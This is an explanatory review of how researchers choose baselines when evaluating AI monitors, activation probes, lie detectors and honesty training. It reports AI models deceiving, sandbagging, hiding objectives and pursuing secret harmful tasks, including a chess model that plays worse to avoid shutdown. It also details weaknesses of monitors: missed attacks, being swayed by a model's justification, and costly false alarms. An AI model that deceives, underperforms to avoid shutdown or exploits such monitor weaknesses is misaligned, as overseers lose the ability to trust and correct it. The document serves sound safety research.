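The natural score for catching errors is the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejects, but this favours the harsh judge, who also rejects 70% of correct solutions. Researchers can correct for this by comparing judges at the same false-alarm rate.

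The choice of score affects the measured size of a gain as well as the ranking. Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairs of models. In those pairs, the F1 score for wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points, and the score for correct solutions rose by 4 to 7. A developer who wants to stop bad code would care most about the larger gain, but a developer whose model rarely makes mistakes would notice little improvement.

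## Baselines for monitoring AI systems

A judge in a debate decides whether an answer is right, while a monitor checks a model's work for misconduct. For example, a monitor might check whether a coding agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) copies passwords while repairing a server.

In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that developers trust picks out suspicious outputs for people to review. This is a natural deployment baseline because a developer needs only an existing model and a prompt. It assumes that the weaker model is trustworthy, affordable to run and competently prompted.

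*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the monitor is aligned and reliable, while the agent may have a hidden goal. A weaker model may well be less able to carry out a secret plan, but it may also be worse at noticing one. The team classified 1,200 cases in which one of six cheap monitors failed on attacks designed to be hard to spot. In 621 cases, the monitor missed the attack completely. In another 545, it described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score.

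Weaker models are popular as monitors mainly because they cost less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that using a monitor as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction could double the cost of a service. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes using much smaller monitors as standard practice at leading AI companies.

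Refining some prompts but not others can make a baseline unfairly weak. Ben-Levi and colleagues tested a monitor that picked out an agent's suspicious steps and then scored them, with hints from security tools. They compared it with the same two-stage monitor without the hints, and with a monitor that read the agent's actions in a single pass using a standard prompt. The version with hints had the highest AUROC with all six models. But the team had refined only the two-stage prompts, so only the two-stage baseline comes close to isolating the effect of the hints. Even that comparison slightly favours the new method, because the team kept only the prompt changes that helped the version with hints.

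A prompt can also seem better than it is if only missed cases are counted. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports that adding worked examples to a monitor's prompt can reduce missed cases but often causes many more false alarms.

### From no monitor to full human review

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 20 are harmful, and staff have time to read 100. They recognise every harmful output they read. The figures for the two models in the table are invented.

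| Who chooses what staff read | Outputs read | Harmful outputs caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 100 | 0.2 |
| Weaker trusted model | 100 | 12 |
| Equally strong model | 100 | 16 |
| Nobody, since staff read everything | 10,000 | 20 |

Outperforming no monitor proves very little, since reviewing outputs at random does that too. Random review is a useful diagnostic baseline because it takes the same staff time as the monitor, so if the monitor catches more, it must have selected outputs more worth reviewing. A developer has no reason to switch to a new method unless it also beats the weaker trusted model or matches it at a lower cost.

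A monitor as strong as the model it monitors would probably catch more than a weaker one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that more capable models generally make better monitors. But an equally strong monitor might have the same hidden goals as the model it monitors, so its score is better evidence of how much a capable reader could find in the text than of what a developer could rely on it to catch.

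Full human review is the upper limit in this example only because the staff never make mistakes. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the freelancers were no more accurate than the model whose answers they checked. Full review also takes much longer. At two minutes per output, staff need 333 hours to read all 10,000 outputs, compared with less than three and a half hours to read 100.

### Equal false alarms and equal cost

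A monitor can catch more harmful outputs just by raising more alarms. Suppose monitor A catches 80% of harmful outputs and flags 5% of harmless ones, while monitor B catches 60% and flags 1%. In the example above, A would raise about 515 alarms a day, of which 16 would be real, and B would raise about 112. Staff who read 100 of a monitor's alarms at random would find about three harmful outputs with A and about 11 with B.

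To compare the monitors fairly, researchers should raise A's threshold until it also flags 1% of harmless outputs, then compare detection rates. Ben-Levi and colleagues also fix the false-alarm rate in advance, because human time is limited. Their rate of 5% would still mean about 500 false alarms a day here.

A fair comparison also has to account for cost. If one monitor is much cheaper than another, a developer could spend the savings on more staff time or on having a larger model check the doubtful cases, and the benefits of that spending should count in the cheaper monitor's favor.

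### Reading activations instead of text

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that reads a model's activations. They told Llama 3.3 70B to be either honest or deceptive, gave it the same factual statements in both cases, and trained a linear probe to detect which instruction the model had received. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

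The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. However, GPT-4o did about as well by reading the text with a suitable prompt, even though the researchers had put more work into the probes. The experiment shows that a probe can detect this kind of deception, but not that it catches anything a text monitor would miss.

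The 1% figure may also be too optimistic for situations where deception is likely. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold on conversations unrelated to deception, and an honest answer about share trading probably resembles a deceptive one more than a chat about recipes does.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, using ten deception datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but was 0.374, worse than guessing, on a test of whether the model lies under pressure about facts it knows.

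Across 2,000 probes trained with different settings, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. A better instruction pair, chosen on separate data, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. Probes therefore need tuning as much as prompts do, and a text monitor that beats a probe with default settings may be beating a weak baseline.

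### What activations add to the text

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, proposed a more useful test than a contest between a probe and a text monitor. They compare a language model that reads only the text with one that also sees the probe's scores for each piece of the text. The boost is the difference in performance:

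boost = score with text and probe − score with text alone

They found that existing deception probes gave small but encouraging boosts.

Comparing a text monitor alone with the same monitor plus a probe can show that the probe is useful even if it catches less on its own. Suppose the text monitor catches 70% of deceptive responses and the probe catches 65%. If the probe catches only responses that the text monitor also catches, adding it doesn't help. But if their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.30 × 0.35, or 89.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because two detectors raise more false alarms than one, and the thresholds would have to rise to compensate.

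A weak text monitor can inflate the boost, because evidence that a stronger monitor would have found in the text then seems to come from the activations. For example, *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares a probe with GPT-5-nano, a small model that reads another model's full reasoning. GPT-5-nano is a realistic choice for a developer who wants a cheap monitor. But even if a probe beat it, a larger model might find the same evidence in the text.

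Researchers can also check whether a probe is just responding to particular words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this by training the same kind of classifier on word counts instead of activations. If the two classifiers do equally well, the probe's success is no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the wording.

*Why2Speak* (2026) uses a similar control to study how models decide whether to intervene. Probes on the model's activations did only slightly better than a word-count classifier before the model had reasoned about the question, and much better afterward. But the classifier used only the original prompt, so some of the later advantage may come from information the model had written down in its reasoning. A baseline that also used the reasoning text would give a better estimate of what the activations add.

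### Probes and prompted monitors on cost

Even if probes find nothing new, they may be worth using because they need so little compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to flag conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and the baselines were prompted or fine-tuned language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A probe took about a million times less compute to run, because the model had already computed the activations while answering the user.

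The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither would be good enough as the only safeguard.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their prompted models did better than probes trained on artificial data, whereas another team had found some probes that beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that they had optimised their prompts extensively. When they also trained their probes on labelled examples from the test domains, the probes beat the best prompted model too. But they didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so this result doesn't show that probes make better use of such data.

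Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and prompted Gemini models spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The prompted models answered only yes or no, so the team couldn't adjust them all to the same false-alarm rate. Instead, they used a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Attacks missed, spread over several turns | Attacks missed, within very long texts |
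|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Probe selected by the team | 2.64% | 0.7% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 27.4% | 55.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

The selected probe's error was close to that of the two larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. According to the paper's text, one of the other probes outperformed all the language models, but in its results table Flash and Pro are slightly ahead of every probe. The prompts were a reasonable baseline, since the team tried eight alternatives and found no significant improvement. They also trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

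The type of probe mattered more than the choice between a good probe and a large language model. The simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short attack in a long document barely affects the result. A researcher who tested only this probe would have concluded that probes were nearly useless on long texts.

Developers can combine monitors in a cascade, where a probe scores every conversation and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. McKenzie and colleagues' cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor while running that monitor on only 40% of conversations. In the Gemini study, sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. A cascade is therefore a better deployment baseline than either of its parts, at least for a developer who can read the model's activations.

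Both studies looked for dangerous or sensitive content in conversations, and most of the evidence of such content is in the text. A probe might have a larger advantage over text monitors if the model were hiding something.

### Monitors that read reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may catch a plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that misbehaving models often state their intentions openly in their reasoning.

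*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best.

Guan and colleagues describe the action-only monitor as a baseline for the monitoring that would remain if future models stopped reasoning in readable text. OpenAI generally uses the monitor that reads everything, including the reasoning. The action-only monitor is therefore a good baseline for measuring how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, but it is too weak a baseline to support a claim of improving on OpenAI's current practice.

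Part of the gain from reading a model's reasoning comes from the choice of test questions. Some evaluations asked whether a hint had influenced the model's answer, or whether the model had used one of the theorems needed to solve a problem, and the final answer may show neither. Tests of sabotage and cheating are more relevant to catching misconduct, and in those tests the monitors that read reasoning caught a high share of cases.

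The score also makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. Guan and colleagues multiply the detection rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone, so a coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They chose this score because it doesn't depend on how often each model misbehaves, which makes models easier to compare. But a monitor that catches 99% of bad cases with a 20% false-alarm rate scores 0.79, the same as one that catches 80% with a 1% rate. On 10,000 harmless outputs, the first would raise 2,000 false alarms and the second 100. They didn't set the monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate on real traffic, though they say false alarms haven't been a major problem when monitoring deception in OpenAI's internal coding work.

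Another comparison favors monitors that read a model's reasoning because of how its cases were selected. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of cases where the model's reasoning acknowledges the influence of a misleading hint. Because the reasoning mentions the hint in all of these cases, a competent monitor that read it would catch nearly all of them. The figure measures how often the answer omits an influence that the reasoning acknowledges, and it excludes cases where both omit it, which make up 11.8% of cases in the study.

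Reading a model's reasoning can occasionally make a monitor worse. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* found cases where a monitor correctly flagged an answer when shown the answer alone, but approved it after reading the model's justification. Researchers should therefore report both the average gain from extra information and how often that information causes a monitor to miss something it would otherwise have caught.

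It is also uncertain how long reasoning will remain useful to monitors. In 2026, OpenAI found that current models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, even when told that someone is monitoring it. But losing useful reasoning could make monitoring much less effective. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that process text by running the same layers repeatedly, and found that action-only monitors did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning. With more repetitions, some final answers became shorter and no longer explained how a cue had influenced them.

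### Probes against action-only monitors

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether probes could replace monitors that read an agent's reasoning if that reasoning became unreliable. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They had trained the probes on about 153,000 other examples of honest and false statements.

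| Test | Best probe (AUROC) | Best action-only monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 14 scenarios | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 628 main tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The AUROCs were nearly equal, but the difference was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged a larger share of the steps after the agent had begun its secret task than Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, did as a monitor. The gap was 25 to 28 percentage points.

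Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes can provide roughly state-of-the-art monitoring at a fraction of the cost. The experiment supports this only in comparison with monitors that can't read the model's reasoning. Such monitors are a sensible baseline for future models whose reasoning is unreliable, but a developer today could use a monitor that reads everything, including the reasoning, as OpenAI does.

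Two action-only monitors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than the best open-weight monitors because their providers blocked some of the requests. The blocks are a drawback for a developer who depends on those services, but the results don't show how well the models could detect sabotage if the requests went through.

The probes may also have had information that the text monitors lacked. The agents had received explicit instructions to carry out the secret task, and traces of those instructions could remain in their activations. A model that had developed a harmful goal by itself would have no such traces. But access to the instructions probably doesn't explain the probes' whole advantage, because the agents' own yes-or-no answers to the inserted question could draw on the same information, and the best probes beat those answers too.

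Finally, the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each step, while an operator may care more about how many tasks trigger an alarm. If an honest agent takes 50 steps per task and each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of its tasks will trigger at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower this figure. Two monitors with the same false-alarm rate per step could therefore interrupt very different numbers of honest tasks, so researchers should compare monitors on both the per-step and per-task rates.

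## Baselines for lie detection and honesty training

A model lies when it makes a statement that contradicts what it believes. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying only if it believes the capital is Canberra. Otherwise it is mistaken. A test of lie detectors therefore needs evidence of what the model believes, as well as an answer key.

The simplest way to detect a lie is to ask a model. A developer can continue the conversation and ask the model whether it just lied, or show the transcript to a model, perhaps the same one, as though another system had written it. Both options need only a prompt, so asking is a natural baseline for deployment. Researchers have often struggled to build more elaborate detectors that beat it, even though a model that has lied once may lie again when asked.

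To find out what a model believes, researchers often ask it the same question with and without pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) used this approach to separate honesty from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

### Training a detector or just asking

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training helps a model recognise its own lies. The lies came from 12 settings. In one, a model playing chess learned that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high, and chose a worse move. In another, a model acting as a family's spokesperson denied a criminal conviction that it had confirmed when asked neutrally.

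In one study, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on half the types of lie and tested it on all of them. On the types used in training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, the detector scored only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. A researcher who tested only the types used in training would have reported a gain of 0.35.

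Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no training. The comparison is inexact because each model apparently judged its own transcripts, and Qwen's lies may have been easier to spot. Still, a developer who can run a larger model should try asking it before training a smaller one.

Models of every size did better when the prompt asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?". Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when addressed directly. A new detector that beats only "Did you lie?" has therefore beaten the weaker baseline.

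Some of these scores may reflect the pressure to lie rather than the lie itself. Most of the prompts included the original instructions, which differed between the honest and dishonest players in the chess example. A detector could score well there based on the threat alone, without using the move. A useful diagnostic baseline would be a detector given the instructions but not the answer.

The trained detectors seem to have learned surface patterns of this kind. Training on one sort of claimed inability helped with the chess lies, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer, in which case it can't confess to it. In one setting, models chose an option because it had a star next to it, then gave a different reason.

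The labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 reviewed the suspected lies and changed about 25% of the labels. On small samples, it agreed with a human annotator 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of lie. If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector that answered only yes or no would have an AUROC of 0.95. A score of 0.98 or 0.99 therefore means either that Qwen's labels had very few errors or that Qwen made some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. The second explanation is plausible because most of the prompts gave Qwen the definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used.

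### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest, shows how much the value of white-box access depends on the black-box baseline. Nineteen teams built lie detectors for three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some of the models had extra training that changed how they lied, including one that claimed Somalia was a type of pasta.

Black-box entries could read each conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. White-box entries could also read the suspect model's activations and the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published these AUROCs for the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus:

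| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' self-evaluation by the suspect model | Black-box | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.513 |
| Organisers' best probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's black-box entry | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's white-box entry | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

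Among the organisers' baselines, white-box methods were 11 points worse than black-box ones. EleutherAI's white-box entry, however, beat the organisers' judge by 19 points. But it beat EleutherAI's own black-box entry, which used the same small judge, by only 2 points. The organisers' judge is therefore too weak a baseline to support the claim that good lie detection requires access to a model's internals.

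The gap also depends on which score is used. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it does not flag. On this measure, the white-box gain is 21 points over the organisers' judge and 6 points over EleutherAI's black-box entry.

Even those smaller gains don't isolate what activations add. EleutherAI's white-box entry combined the black-box method with a second test, which showed the suspect model its own conversation as if it were someone else's, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The entry used a probe only when the conversation involved software tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. Much of the white-box gain may therefore have come from the added question.

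The average hides a large difference between the datasets. The organisers' judge scored within 4 points of the maximum on Iris but close to chance on Notus. EleutherAI's black-box entry improved on it by less than 1 point on Iris and by 33 points on Notus. The judge would have seemed to need no improvement if the contest had used only Iris, and nearly useless if it had used only Notus.

A stronger judge can also make up for a lack of access to the model's internals. In the first week, one black-box entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, ahead of EleutherAI's 0.71 and every white-box entry at the time. The organisers disqualified it because its judge was stronger than the rules allowed. That rule suits a test of whether weak models can oversee strong ones, but a developer who trusts a stronger judge would need to use it as the baseline.

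EleutherAI's results are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried about 290 versions of its detectors and could see its leaderboard scores as it went. A rival team, SAIN, overtook it on the last day with about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track, also a gap of about 2 points between the tracks. The organisers had not yet announced the final ranking on hidden test data when EleutherAI published its account.

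### When the judge checks facts

EleutherAI's black-box method works in four steps:

1. The judge sees the question without the suspect model's reply and answers it.
2. The judge rewrites the reply as a list of plain factual claims.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, treating one confident false claim as enough to make it deceptive.
4. The judge decides again with the two options in the opposite order, to cancel out any preference for the first one.

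The judge is mostly fact-checking. It uses its own knowledge as a proxy for the suspect model's beliefs, which works because language models are trained on much of the same text.

EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it got wrong every time. It then paired every question with the same reply, in which the model says that it doesn't know. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, so its wording can't help a judge tell them apart. Three judges still had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge model could answer the question correctly gave a higher AUROC, about 0.82.

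The obvious objection is that this stops working once a model knows more than its judge. A judge that can't answer a question can't tell a lie from an unfamiliar correct answer, or work out whether the suspect model should have known the right one. EleutherAI expects fact-checking to become less effective as models improve, for example when AI agents do original research. An agent may also mislead people without making a false claim, by leaving out evidence or distorting a report. FAR.AI's deception team similarly argues, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that reading a model's internals is more promising.

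The objection is a good reason to expect this baseline to weaken, but it doesn't show that probes will do better. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but fell below chance on at least one, giving lies lower deception scores than honest statements. Researchers could test the objection directly by choosing questions that the suspect model can answer and the judge can't. If a white-box detector beat a well-tuned judge on those questions, that would be much better evidence that reading internals helps.

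### Training models to be honest

Developers can also try to make models lie less. The simplest baseline is the model before training, and a harder one to beat is that same model with a prompt asking for honesty. Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (November 2025) compared several methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning the models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised their average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, even though the training examples were unrelated to the tests. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

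The 25-point gain is over the untrained model. A developer would also want to know how much the best prompts achieve without the training.

The same study tested lie detection. Asking a model to classify its own statements gave an AUROC of 0.82, and the best method, which asked a model trained for honesty instead, reached 0.88. That is 0.38 above guessing but only 0.06 above asking the original model. Probes and other more complex methods did worse than the simple ones.

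Asking can also fail completely. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. According to the same roundup, this training used 770 examples and also taught GPT-4.1 to admit to hidden objectives, raising its F1 score for reporting whether it had one from 0 to 0.98. A score of 0 means the original model never correctly confessed, so any method that produced some true confessions would have beaten it. A second model reading the transcript would be a harder baseline to beat. The training affects only what the model admits and doesn't stop it from pursuing the objective.

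### Censored models

Most of these experiments use models that researchers have instructed or trained to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims about these topics but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have learned the facts.

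The team tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model originally revealed 26% of the relevant facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, none of them about censored topics, it revealed 73%.

Two baselines suggest that only part of such gains comes from teaching honesty. Putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt made the models much more honest, but so did filling the prompt with ordinary chat. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard set of chat examples, also helped, though less than fine-tuning on honesty examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that both prompting and fine-tuning may work partly by disrupting the models' censorship.

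The team preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. They note that the untrained models would have scored much lower on the refused questions, and they expect that a known method for removing refusals would then have easily beaten the others. With those questions, the same techniques could have shown larger gains and ranked differently.

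For lie detection, the team showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This method worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model used as the upper reference point. Probes did worse than this method on the larger Qwen model and about as well on the smaller one.

Asking for a confession was less reliable, as in the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues. The larger model gave more false alarms when the question was about "your last response", and the smaller one confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. The task was somewhat easier for all the detectors than it would be in practice, because the team left out answers that were only partly true.

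### Whether the models believe what they deny

These comparisons are reliable only if researchers have correctly labeled when a model lied. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a detector requires unambiguous examples of both honesty and deception, including strategic deception, which poses the most serious risks. Such examples are hard to find. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

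*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, surveys seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive. It finds little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of those teams wrote that its models, which deliberately did badly on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

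One of the better-supported families of models is trained to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested this belief indirectly, for example by asking for a French translation whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. One earlier model, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of cases, so it is unclear whether such a model is lying when it denies knowing the user's gender.

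The problem affects Liars' Bench, a collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. They found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings, and other researchers have cited this result as evidence that lie detection generalises poorly. In one setting, a model answers a multiple-choice question about dangerous science correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when the wording suggests a harmful purpose, and Liars' Bench counts the incorrect answer as a lie.

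Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for this setting, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. The real limit is probably higher because the checking model also makes mistakes, but a low score in this setting is still weak evidence against a detector. The problem applies only to this setting, not to the whole collection.

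EleutherAI makes a different objection, to how Liars' Bench defines lying. The benchmark counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, even if the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. In one example, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. A detector that classified this response as honest would lose points, though few people would call the response a lie.

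Bad labels can also make direct questioning look less effective than it is. Llama 3.3 70B, the most widely used base for these trained models, tends to report doing things it hasn't done. Before any such training, it reported four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, on 31 of 160 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on 1 and 4. A detector may therefore outperform direct questioning of Llama because Llama's descriptions of itself are unusually inaccurate.

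### Detectors tested on verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. These models mention the hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. To check that the belief was more than a habit of phrasing, they tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other, and the models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. The gender figures needn't reach 100%, because the models could often answer properly without using the belief.

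The team tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The first is a probe on the model's statement, following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second is a new probe that reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The third is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
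|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. The "did you lie?" probe is clearly the best of them by balanced accuracy, but it has the same AUROC as the probe on the statement. The difference in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which the team set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the original statement probe's threshold had been set incorrectly, and correcting it lowered the detection rate on one dataset from 96% to 73%.

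The obvious missing baseline is the model's own answer to "did you lie?". The new probe reads activations at that answer, so comparing the two would show what the activations add. The answer alone would probably do badly on the models that the team trained to deny their behaviour. But the comparison would be informative for prompted lies, because only half of the lie-inducing prompts included an instruction to keep up the lie under questioning.

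A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answers and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The team cautions that the test favours this judge. They had removed training examples in which the reasoning didn't clearly show the model's belief, so a judge that read the reasoning could usually find it.

On the prompted lies, the same judge may have been too weak a baseline for models that don't write out their reasoning. It scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.84 and 0.81 for the probe on the statement. These were trivia questions that the models had answered correctly without pressure, so a judge that flagged every wrong answer would probably have done very well, as the fact-checking judges did on Iris. The team also searched over several settings for the probes but didn't tune the judge's threshold, which counted a lie only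 when the judge's confidence was at least 8 out of 10.

Fact-checking can't solve the gender test, because no public fact reveals what a model secretly assumes about a user. White-box methods have the most to offer on tests like this, but so far the best probe only partly succeeds. It did well when a prompt told the model to hide its belief, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but did worse when the team trained the model to hide it.

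Verifying beliefs also limits which lies researchers can study. To show that a model is lying, they must detect its real belief by some other method, so the test leaves out any lie that no method can detect. A detector's score may therefore be higher than its accuracy on the lies that matter most. Researchers can at least avoid favouring one detector by verifying beliefs with evidence that none of the detectors use, such as the French translations.
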